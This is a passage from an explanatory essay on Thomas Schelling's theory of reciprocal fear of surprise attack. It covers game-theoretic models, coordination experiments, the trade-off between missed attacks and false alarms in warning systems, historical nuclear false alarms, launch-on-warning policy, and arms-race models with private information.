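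For nuclear war the payoffs might be very different. Suppose peace is worth 0 to North, a successful surprise attack −80, simultaneous attack −100 and being surprised −105. North loses 80 if it attacks when South would have held back, but if South does attack, North is only 5 worse off for having held back. It should therefore attack only if it thinks the chance of an attack by South is above 94 per cent. Now suppose surprise attacks are much more effective, so that a successful one is worth −20 to North and being surprised −140, with simultaneous attack still at −100. The threshold falls to one third. Peace is still far better for North than any war, but a weaker suspicion is enough to make it attack.

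Schelling then let the players move in turn, to imitate the back and forth of "he thinks I think". North may attack or wait, then South may attack or wait, and so on for a fixed number of turns. On each turn, the player moving has a small chance of attacking irrationally. The players can work out what to do by reasoning backward from the last turn. The last player to move will choose to wait, since peace is better than a surprise attack. The player before can foresee that, and so has to worry only about an irrational attack. On each earlier turn, a player considers all the irrational attacks that might still come.

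Small chances add up over many turns. A 5 per cent chance at each turn comes to 40 per cent over ten turns and 64 per cent over twenty, so it may be safe to wait in a short game but not in a long one. If the total is too high for either player, whoever moves first attacks at once. Otherwise, neither player ever chooses to attack. Spreading the same total chance over more turns makes no difference. Longer chains of suspicion don't make the players more afraid, because they add no new danger.

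### Can the two sides count on each other?

Schelling's result depends on what the two sides know and on whether they trust each other to choose joint peace. If North did not know South's true chance of attack, or what South believed about North, its fears could exceed the known danger. A later section covers this kind of uncertainty. But even if both sides knew all of this, it isn't obvious that they would choose joint peace, however rational they were.

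Joint attack is still an equilibrium when both chances of irrational attack are 0.2. If North expects South to attack, North gets 0 by attacking and −0.4 by holding back. Schelling ruled out joint attack by assuming that both sides would see the better outcome and choose it. He admitted that this assumption was questionable if peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because someone might then attack to be safe. He included that possibility in the fixed chance of irrational attack.

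A fixed chance doesn't capture this kind of doubt well. Suppose North thinks there is a probability *q* that South will deliberately attack, on top of its 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally. The total chance of attack is 0.2 + 0.8*q*, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when *q* is 0.375. If South's chance of irrational attack rises to 0.4, the total reaches 0.5 when *q* is only about 0.17. North can then tolerate less than half as much doubt about South's intentions. South, knowing this, has more reason to doubt North. Because neither side fully trusts the other to hold back, each side's fear could increase the other's even though both known chances are below the threshold.

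The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005) published *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* when it awarded the two men the Nobel memorial prize in economics. In the paper, the academy noted that not all game theorists share Schelling's view that peace is the most plausible outcome. It also judged that Schelling's formal model did not fully capture his intuition, because game theorists in 1958 lacked a proper framework for players who do not know each other's payoffs.

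In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) explained why theorists should not simply rule out the worse equilibrium. In his example, two people each get 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that person gets 40 and the other gets 0. Myerson imagined two islands where pairs of people play this game every day. On one island everyone expects friendliness, and on the other everyone expects aggression. The islanders are equally rational and have the same opportunities, but those on the aggressive island are poorer. Anyone there who is friendly alone gets 0 instead of 20. To escape, the islanders have to change their expectations together, and Myerson thought this would take a leader whom they all accepted. Rival nuclear powers usually have no such leader, although a treaty or an established habit of restraint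 might partly serve the same purpose.

In another footnote, Schelling suggested that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check each other's understanding, they could informally agree not to shoot, and neither would then have a reason to cheat. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this kind of argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In Schelling's table, North does better when South holds back, whether or not North plans to attack. South's restraint raises North's payoff from −0.5 to 1 if North holds back too, and from 0 to 0.5 if North attacks. North would therefore promise peace in either case, so South learns nothing from the promise. Schelling was right that neither side gains by breaking the agreement if it is sure the other will keep it, but the agreement may not make them sure.

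In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested this with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each volunteer played ten rounds for money, with a different partner each time. In one game, two trusting players got 1,000 points each and two cautious players got 700 each. If only one was cautious, that player got 900 and the trusting partner got nothing. Some pairs announced their intentions before choosing. Both partners announced the trusting choice 130 times, but in only 32 of those cases did both keep to it.

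In another game, the cautious choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so a cautious player had no reason to mislead anyone. In that game, both partners kept an agreement to trust each other 137 times out of 148. Volunteers who could not communicate behaved similarly in the two games, which suggests that the motive for making a false promise caused most of the difference, as Aumann had predicted. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives more support to Schelling, since players coordinated well when they sent their message before choosing what to do.

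The Manchester game was also a harder test than Schelling's example. Caution became the better choice there once a player thought there was a one-in-eight chance that their partner would be cautious, whereas North can tolerate a 50 per cent chance of attack. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) showed in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* how much this difference matters. They combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments and ran a new experiment with a wider range of payoffs. To measure how risky trust was in each game, they used the highest chance of a cautious partner at which trusting was still the better choice, which is exactly 1 − *h* in Schelling's game.

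The higher this threshold was, the more people made the choice that was best for both. In the earlier experiments, most did so by the eighth round when the threshold was two thirds. When it was one half or lower, the share ranged from none to all of the players across sessions. Dal Bó and colleagues found that people do not reliably choose the better equilibrium just because they can see it. They are more likely to choose it when trusting the other player is less risky. The players risked only a few points, not a nuclear war, and governments may be much more cautious about attacking than volunteers are about trusting. Still, the results are a reason not to assume, as Schelling did, that the two sides will trust each other in a crisis.

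### Nervousness brings the spiral back

Schelling found that his model produced the growing fear he was looking for if the householder fired out of nervousness instead of calculation. Suppose the householder and the burglar both prefer not to shoot, but each becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened. When the householder sees that the burglar might shoot, he becomes nervous, which makes him more dangerous. The burglar notices and becomes more nervous, which frightens the householder further.

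Schelling described this as a pair of linked equations and gave no numbers. Suppose, for example, that each man has a 5 per cent chance of firing even if the other seems harmless, and that each percentage point of danger he sees in the other adds half a point to his own chance. When each man sees a 5 per cent danger in the other, his own chance rises to 7.5 per cent. When he sees 7.5 per cent, it rises to 8.75 per cent, and the increases keep shrinking until both chances settle at 10 per cent. Mutual reaction has doubled the original danger, so the multiplier is 2.

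If each percentage point of danger adds *k* points to the other man's chance, and *k* is below 1, the multiplier is

1 / (1 − *k*).

At *k* = 0.8, the multiplier is 5, and the original 5 per cent grows to 25 per cent. If *k* is 1 or more, the rise continues until someone fires. The multiplier in the simplest Keynesian model of national income has the same formula, with *k* as the share of extra income that people spend.

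The fear spiral returns because each man's chance of firing responds directly to his fear. The householder doesn't decide by comparing payoffs, and any increase in his fear makes him a little more likely to shoot. North and South each compare two payoffs and pick the larger, so a slightly greater danger either leaves their decision unchanged or reverses it.

Shared knowledge can also calm both men. The householder has less to fear if he knows that the burglar may have forgotten to load his gun. If the burglar knows that the householder knows this, he has less reason to expect a shot in self-defence. Schelling noted that his game included the chance that a player attacks when he should not, but left out the chance that he fails to attack when he should.

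Schelling's original question was about rational players, so nervousness does not answer it, though it may describe frightened people well. A rational player who sees more danger may change his mind about attacking, but it is harder to see why he would choose to be slightly more likely to attack. One of Schelling's two explanations is that a government may consist of several people who vote. Suppose a council of nine needs a majority of those present to order an attack. At first, four members favour attacking, and the motion passes only if at least two of the five opponents happen to be absent. When fear increases slightly, one more member changes sides, and the motion now passes if everyone attends. The chance that the council attacks therefore rises with its fear, even though each member has a definite threshold.

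The other explanation is an imperfect warning system. A government that is more afraid of attack may accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Schelling devoted the second half of his chapter to this possibility.

### Where Schelling differs from Merton

Suppose neither North nor South would ever attack irrationally, but each attacks because it expects the other to. They could have expected peace and had it, so their expectation of war caused the war. This satisfies Biggs's first requirement for a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he also requires that someone mistake the direction of cause, and neither side does. Each knows that the other is attacking only because it expects to be attacked. Explaining the process to them would tell them nothing new, and each would still be worse off if it alone held back. The expectation of joint attack is self-enforcing,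 like the expectation in Britain that everyone will drive on the left.

If South has a known 0.8 chance of attacking irrationally, the war is even less like Merton's bank run. South is likely to attack, so North's fear is neither false nor arbitrary, and expecting peace would not make it safe for North to hold back.

North's fear is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense only if North is mistaken. Suppose each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, but North believes that South's chance is 0.6. North therefore decides to attack, and South learns of this in time to launch its own attack. North takes South's attack as proof that it was right, although its own false belief caused the attack. If North had known the true figure and the two sides had trusted each other, both would have held back, with a 64 per cent chance of peace. Showing North the correct figure beforehand could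 have prevented the war, so this case also passes Biggs's rough test.

A mistake about motives could have the same effect. North might believe that South prefers a successful surprise attack to peace, when South wants peace as much as North does. In either case, accurate information about South could remove North's reason to attack. But it would not help two sides who already understand each other and still expect war. They would need to change the payoffs, reduce the chance of an irrational attack, or find a way for both to start expecting peace.

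## Warning systems: how fear makes war by false alarm more likely

In Schelling's first game, a slight increase in fear either reversed a side's decision about attacking or didn't change it. An imperfect warning system lets a side respond by degrees, because it can choose how much evidence of an attack to require before launching its own weapons. Schelling argued that adding such a system to the game is enough to bring back the spiral of fear, even if both sides calculate carefully.

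### Two kinds of error

A radar crew can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, in which case its government may launch a "retaliation" that is really a first strike. Schelling, who used this example, accepted that a government could reduce both errors by spending more. With given equipment, though, it can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

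US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar. The satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch, but not so sensitive that they flood officers with irrelevant signals. In 1979 officers held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have meant a threat to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones.

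Call the two sides 1 and 2. A side's reliability, *R*, is the chance that it identifies a real attack in time to avoid surprise. Its false-alarm chance, *B*, is the chance that it attacks because of a false warning. Since a more sensitive system produces more false alarms, *B* rises with *R*, which Schelling wrote as *B* = *f*(*R*). Finally, *A* is the chance that the side attacks for any other reason, like the "irrational" attacks in the first game. Its total chance of attacking is

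*P* = 1 − (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*).

If *A* is 10 per cent and *B* is 3 per cent, *P* is 12.7 per cent.

### Choosing a setting

The payoffs are the same as before, except that an attack now achieves surprise only if the other side's warning fails. If side 1 attacks alone, it gets *h*(1 − *R*₂) on average. If side 2 attacks alone, side 1 gets −*h*(1 − *R*₁). Peace is still worth 1 and simultaneous attack 0, so the expected value for side 1 is

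*V*₁ = (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂) + *P*₁(1 − *P*₂)*h*(1 − *R*₂) − *P*₂(1 − *P*₁)*h*(1 − *R*₁).

The three terms cover peace, an attack by side 1 alone and an attack by side 2 alone.

Suppose *h* is 0.5, side 2's reliability is 0.8, and side 1 would attack only after a warning. The table gives side 1's expected value for each of the three settings it can choose, depending on how likely side 2 is to attack.

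| Side 1's setting | Reliability | False-alarm chance | Side 2 attacks: 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50 | 1% | **0.929** | 0.743 | 0.372 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 3% | 0.920 | **0.759** | 0.438 |
| Sensitive | 0.95 | 10% | 0.863 | 0.724 | **0.444** |

When the danger is small, side 1 does best with the cautious setting, because false alarms would harm it more than the occasional missed attack. As the danger grows, it does better to accept more false alarms, though it never decides to start a war.

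If side 1 can vary its setting continuously, it should raise its reliability until a little more would cost as much as it gains. Let *C* be the average cost to side 1 of a false alarm:

*C* = (1 − *P*₂)[1 − *h*(1 − *R*₂)] − *P*₂*h*(1 − *R*₁).

If side 2 is not attacking, side 1's mistake replaces peace with an attack that may or may not achieve surprise. If side 2 happens to be attacking anyway, the mistake saves side 1 from the risk of being surprised, which is why the second part is subtracted. The best setting satisfies

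*f* ′(*R*₁) × *C* = *P*₂*h*(1 − *B*₁),

where *f* ′(*R*₁) is the rate at which false alarms increase as reliability rises. The left side of the equation is the cost of slightly more reliability. The right side is the benefit, which side 1 gets only if side 2 attacks and side 1 has not already launched by mistake. Side 1's own *A* has dropped out of the equation, because the warning system makes no difference if side 1 is going to attack for some other reason.

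When side 2 becomes more likely to attack, side 1 gains more from reliability and loses less from a false alarm. Side 1 therefore chooses a more sensitive setting, and *B*₁ goes up. Schelling noted that this may not happen if side 2 has also become harder to surprise, because side 1 would then gain less from a mistaken attack, which can outweigh its greater fear.

### How the two settings drive each other up

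Side 2 faces the same choice. It sees that side 1 has become more likely to attack by mistake, so it makes its own system more sensitive, which gives side 1 a reason to increase its system's sensitivity again.

Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Let *s*₁ be the number of percentage points that side 1 adds to its false-alarm chance when side 2's rises by one point, and let *s*₂ be side 2's reaction to side 1. Suppose both are 0.5, and a new fault adds 1 point to side 1's false-alarm chance. Side 2 adds 0.5, side 1 adds another 0.25, side 2 adds 0.125, and so on. Side 1's total increase is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.33 points. In general, the multiplier is

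1 / (1 − *s*₁*s*₂).

If both reactions are 0.9, the multiplier is about 5.3, so a fault that directly adds 1 point ends up adding more than 5. If the product *s*₁*s*₂ is 1 or more, the increases do not shrink, and the two chances keep rising until something else stops them. Schelling called the system stable if the product is below 1.

In the example of the nervous householder and burglar, the multiplier was 2 when each reacted by half a point. It is lower here because the fault affects only side 1, whereas both men began with some danger of their own. Side 2's chance also rises by about 0.67 points, which brings the two sides' combined rise to 2 points.

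A point can be stable in this sense and still be dangerous. In an example with numbers Wilson chose only for illustration, even the least sensitive system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a mistaken attack. Solving his equations gives a stable point at which each side has about a 68 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. The multiplier there is only about 1.4, but the chance that neither side attacks is just 10 per cent.

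An alert may also be hard to end. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) imagined both sides going on extraordinary alert after an accident. Each might deter the other while its alert lasted, but the first to relax would be exposed. Meanwhile, both would be more likely to have false alarms and to take them seriously. He suggested that the two governments plan in advance how to stand down together.

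### Why both sides might prefer no warning

If the two sides are identical and use the same setting, each is as likely to surprise the other as to be surprised. The gains and losses from surprise cancel out, leaving each side with an expected value of (1 − *P*)². False alarms can only reduce that value. Schelling concluded that if the two sides had to have identical systems, they would do best to agree to have none.

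However, neither side would want to keep the agreement. Suppose each side has a 10 per cent chance of attacking for other reasons, *h* is 0.5, and each must choose either no warning system or the middle setting from the earlier table. The expected values are as follows, with side 1's first.

| | Side 2 has no system | Side 2 uses the middle setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 has no system** | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.74, 0.83 |
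| **Side 1 uses the middle setting** | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.76, 0.76 |

Deciding whether to have a warning system is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by having one whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both have one than when neither does.

Inspectors could perhaps confirm that a country had no warning radars. They would find it much harder to check an agreement to use the radars cautiously, because caution depends mostly on future decisions, such as how long a commander will wait to be sure. If one side broke the agreement, the other might find out only when the war began, too late to impose a penalty. *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the American military's procedures for avoiding and managing warning errors, and suggests a more modest first step, that nuclear-armed states share such procedures. This would show a rival the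 written rules, but not whether officers would follow them in a crisis.

Another reason to keep a warning system is that it makes a deliberate surprise attack less likely to succeed, and so less attractive. With *h* at 0.5 and both reliabilities at 0.8, the threshold belief rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If *h* were above 1, the two sides would need some warning for peace to be better than a surprise attack. A side may also prefer some warning to none if it is less likely than its rival to attack for other reasons, or if it fears a third country.

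Schelling warned that some improvements to sensors could increase the chance of a false alarm, though he also suggested that the richer side might even pay to improve the other's sensors. The chance can rise when an improvement reduces false alarms much more at the most sensitive setting than at the others. Suppose new equipment reduces the false-alarm chances at the three settings from 1, 3 and 10 per cent to 0.5, 2 and 3.5 per cent. If side 2 has a 20 per cent chance of attacking, side 1's best choice changes from the middle setting, with a 3 per cent chance of false alarm, to the most sensitive one, with a 3.5 per cent chance. Side 1 is better off, but side 2 is in more danger.

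### A model borrowed from economics

Wilson bases his case for the influence of Schelling's economic training largely on this model. In his work on national income, Schelling had written pairs of equations in which each quantity adjusted to the other, plotted them as crossing lines and checked whether the crossing point was stable. His condition for the two warning systems is the same test. The economist Paul Samuelson was so impressed by one of Schelling's earlier graphs that he called it the "Schelling diagram". Schelling never acknowledged a connection between the two kinds of stability, in print or in his correspondence with Wilson.

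The borrowed method assumes that each side treats the other's current chance of attack as fixed and never foresees that the other will respond in turn. Wilson points out that William Fellner, Schelling's undergraduate teacher, had criticised this assumption in a well-known model of two competing producers. Fellner argued that producers whose forecasts kept failing would start to doubt them and change their behaviour.

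This weakens the model as an account of how rational governments would behave over time. A government that understood the process might choose a less sensitive setting to calm its rival, which would slow or prevent the spiral. But the result does not depend entirely on short-sightedness. Schelling also considered a version in which each side chooses its setting once, knowing the other's equipment but not its choice. Any stable resting point of the first version is also an equilibrium of this one. The multiplier still applies, as a comparison of the equilibria before and after a new source of danger appears. So two sides that foresee each other's choices can still end up with more false alarms than either wants.

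Wilson also traced how the word "stability" spread. Schelling's paper circulated at RAND in the spring of 1958. Albert Wohlstetter had argued for years that American bombers needed protection, and that September he pencilled into a draft that it took ingenuity to "devise a stable equilibrium". By December, Schelling was using "stable" to mean that neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Other strategists adopted the term in that sense, although Schelling's original model contained no protected weapons.

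Wilson concludes that strategists used the idea to justify policies they already favoured. His evidence from the drafts is persuasive about where the word came from. It also shows that Schelling's 1958 mathematics had not proved the case for protecting weapons, but not that protecting them was a mistake.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had several serious false alarms within eight months. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed it too. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, explains that software simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display. Ten fighters took off,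 as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

Elsewhere, the National Security Archive reports in a headline that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was *no* attack. The second account is more plausible, since Hart and Goldwater found that officers never called the final conference that would have brought in the president.

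In a well-known story about that night, William Odom called his boss, President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when Odom, his military assistant, called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Odom's notes, published in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened that night, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

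In the next incident, on 14 March 1980, American sensors detected real missiles, which the Soviet Union had launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as a test. The projected landing area for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to Brzezinski that officers ended their emergency conference after five minutes, when they established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the Strategic Air Command had changed the readiness of its forces.

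The alarm of 3 June 1980 is the best documented. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. A faulty circuit was randomly replacing zeros with 2s in messages.

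Hart and Goldwater reported that officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The officers could check NORAD's messages against the sensors because three of the four command posts had separate displays of submarine-launched attacks, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD. The fault reappeared on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

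The senators judged that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because senior leaders would have had to take many more steps first. They defended the bomber alert as a sensible precaution. Neither judgement shows how Soviet officers might have reacted to the alert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that the November incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether an American alert might set off a chain reaction in Soviet warning centres, a defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

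### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* recounts that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false.

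Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar had shown nothing unusual. But the radar would have picked up real missiles only minutes later, so the lack of a detection was still weak evidence. Petrov told *The Washington Post*, in an account reproduced by the National Security Archive, that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". About 23 minutes passed before he could be sure that no missiles were coming.

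Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, and he may have remembered it as more orderly than it was. He also did not control any missiles. His judgement kept a false report from being confirmed, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed it.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. The warning went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

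### Do tense times make officers readier to believe an alarm?

In Schelling's model, a side that is more afraid accepts weaker evidence of an attack. A careful officer has some reason to do so. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times more likely if an attack has begun than if it has not. For an officer who had put the chance that an attack was under way at one in a million, the alarm raises it to about one in 1,000, but for one who had put it at one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to about 50 per cent.

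But frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. If they become so common that an alarm is only 100 times more likely during an attack than at other times, the officer who first put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 should now put it at about 9 per cent. Making a warning system more sensitive may therefore lead officers to trust it less.

The evidence from 1979 and 1980 mostly suggests that officials grew more sceptical of warnings. Relations between the superpowers were worse in June 1980 than in the previous November, since the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in between. Yet NORAD launched no fighters in June, and the president's command post moved into position without taking off. On 6 June it did not move at all, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day. The Strategic Air Command had ordered its duty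 officer to alert the bombers at any sign of a missile attack. It also changed this rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors.

Officers held 69 conferences on possibly threatening detections in the first half of 1980, or 11.5 a month, up from 6.5 a month in 1979. Greater suspicion might explain the increase, but so might more Soviet launches or changes to the sensors.

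Petrov dismissed the 1983 alarm even though, according to the National Security Archive (2018), senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year. His decision is a counterexample to the idea that tension makes everyone more credulous. The 1995 warning reached the president in a much calmer period. Chatham House, a British research institute, compared the two incidents to see how far tension affects such decisions. Two cases are too few to settle the question, particularly since there was a real rocket in 1995 but no missile in 1983.

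None of these alarms came at the height of a confrontation. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that officials might have been jumpier in 1979 or 1980 if the alarms had coincided with a serious crisis or a Soviet missile test. The standing orders that governments write beforehand may also matter more than the few minutes available to an officer. American leaders who feared a surprise attack had already put bombers on fifteen-minute alert in the 1950s, which increased the risk even if no radar operator became more nervous. These rules provide the clearest support for Schelling's mechanism, while the operators mostly worked against it.

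### Launch on warning today

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. It saves missiles that an attack would destroy, but relies on evidence that could be wrong. American planners added a similar option, "launch under attack", to their war plans in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, thought this weakened an earlier safeguard, the need to confirm an attack before responding.

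The United States still has this option but says it does not rely on it. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia as one of the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. Neither policy requires a president to launch.

The main recent change may be in China, which for decades planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later. China now says it is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", along with the survivability of its weapons, in official wording collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The Pentagon said in a December 2025 report that China was making progress towards launching a counterstrike on warning, but the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours arms reductions, noted that the Chinese wording did not confirm this.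 According to Wikipedia's *Launch on warning*, Chinese military writers have implied that launch on warning is compatible with China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but a launch in response to a false alarm would break that pledge.

American plans could affect how quickly other countries feel they must respond. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading a review of nuclear strategy, was reported to want less emphasis on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. The Arms Control Association welcomed this in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), arguing that plans for damage limitation encourage Russia or China to launch sooner if they believe an attack has begun. In Schelling's terms, a rival that would lose less in a surprise attack can make its warning system less sensitive. But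 Colby also wanted more options for using nuclear weapons in regional wars, which the association thought would increase the risk of nuclear war.

Governments can also reduce false alarms by announcing missile tests in advance. In July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, and several countries in the region complained that they got little notice. The next month the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches (Arms Control Association, 2026). The notice also has to reach the people watching the radar, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket.

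Artificial intelligence could change the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, nuclear-armed states are rapidly adopting AI in military operations, potentially including nuclear command and communications. In 2021 an American national commission on AI recommended that governments affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Rome Declaration, issued in July 2026 by Nobel laureates and policy experts meeting at the Vatican's invitation, called for a treaty against "reckless" uses of AI in nuclear operations.

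Even if humans keep the launch decision, AI could make the evidence they rely on less reliable. In June 1980, officers recognised that a warning of attack was false partly because separate sources of data disagreed. If the same AI system interpreted both satellite and radar data and made the same mistake with each, officers would lose that check. Software that distinguished missiles from other signals more accurately would help them, provided their governments did not use the improvement to justify launching on less evidence.

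## Private doubts: how a small suspicion can spread between rational rivals

In Schelling's first game, North and South knew each other's payoffs, and fear did not grow. Real governments know less about each other. North may prefer peace to a successful surprise attack and think South probably does too, but still be unable to rule out that South is waiting for a chance to strike. South may have the same doubt about North. Economists later added such private doubts to their models and found that the fear spiral can return even if nobody panics, no radar fails and both sides reason correctly.

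### An arms race that almost nobody wants

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) begins with two governments that decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. Building costs a government *c* but brings a small gain, μ, if the other does not build. A government that does not build loses *d* if the other does. The table shows one government's payoffs.

| | Other government builds | Other government does not build |
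|---|---|---|
| **Builds** | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| **Does not build** | −*d* | 0 |

Each government knows its own cost, which may include political trouble and moral objections as well as money. It knows only how likely each possible cost is for the other government. If a government's cost is below μ, it builds regardless of what the other does. A government with a higher cost would prefer that neither side built, but since *d* is larger than any possible cost, it would rather build than be left behind.

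Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, *d* is 1,250 and μ is 2. Only one government in 500 has a cost below 2 and is therefore certain to build. A government with a cost of 3 would lose about 1 by building alone. But if it doesn't build, it has a 0.2 per cent chance of losing 1,250, an expected loss of 2.5, so it builds. Every government with a cost below about 4.5 builds for the same reason. This raises the chance of facing a builder to 0.45 per cent, so governments with slightly higher costs build too. The process continues until every government builds.

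Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race is the only equilibrium if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*,

where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less. They called this the multiplier condition. To see why it works, imagine a government with cost *c* that expects every government with a lower cost to build. If it does not build, its expected loss is *F*(*c*) × *d*. If that is at least as large as the cost of building, the small gain μ tips the balance and it builds too. In the example, 40 per cent of governments have costs below 400, and 0.4 × 1,250 is 500, so a government with a cost of 400 builds. If only 1 per cent had costs below 400, the expected loss would be 12.5 and the spiral would stop before it got that far.

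Governments that would never build can also stop the spread. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) allow for such governments by letting some costs exceed *d*. If costs in the example run up to 1,500 instead of 1,000, one government in six would never build, and the share that builds settles at 0.8 per cent, about six times the 0.13 per cent that would build whatever their rivals did. The multiplier is again 1/(1 − *k*), as for the nervous householder and burglar, but *k* is now (*d* − μ) divided by the highest possible cost.

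### The same spiral in Schelling's game

Baliga and Sjöström suggested that their model could also describe a decision to start a war. Suppose North and South play Schelling's game, but each side knows only its own first-strike advantage, *h*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.30 and 1.02. Peace is still worth 1, and simultaneous attack is still worth 0. A side that holds back while the other attacks gets −0.9.

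If South attacks with probability *p*, North's expected payoff is *h*(1 − *p*) from attacking and (1 − *p*) − 0.9*p* from holding back. North's threshold belief is therefore

(1 − *h*) / (1 − *h* + 0.9).

If *h* is 0.95, North attacks once it estimates the danger to be above about 5 per cent, but if *h* is 0.30, it attacks only when its estimate is above 44 per cent.

About 2.8 per cent of sides have an *h* above 1 and attack no matter what they expect the other side to do. Starting from these, each round in the table adds the sides that would attack because of the danger found in the round before. The rounds are steps in the reasoning, since each side makes only one decision. The last column repeats the calculation for a case in which the loss from being surprised is 0.3 instead of 0.9.

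| Round | Attacks if *h* is above | Share attacking, cost 0.9 | Share attacking, cost 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 18.6% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 31.4% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 0.59 | 60.0% | 4.9% |
| 7 | any value | 100% | 4.9% |

The second column gives the cutoffs for a cost of 0.9. At this cost, both sides are certain to attack, even though there is a 94.5 per cent chance that both would prefer peace to a successful surprise attack.

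The spiral returns because the sides have different thresholds. In Schelling's game, every rational side had the same threshold, so a slight increase in danger changed either nobody's decision or everybody's. If every side outside the 2.8 per cent had an *h* of 0.66, the average in this example, none of them would attack until the danger passed 27 per cent. When the thresholds are spread out, each small increase in danger leads a few more sides to attack.

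At a cost of 0.3, the share settles near 5 per cent, but both sides attacking is also an equilibrium. If each side somehow came to believe that the other was more than 56 per cent likely to attack, the same reasoning would lead both to certain war. That belief would be arbitrary in Biggs's sense, because a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At a cost of 0.9, two sides that reasoned carefully could not keep expecting peace.

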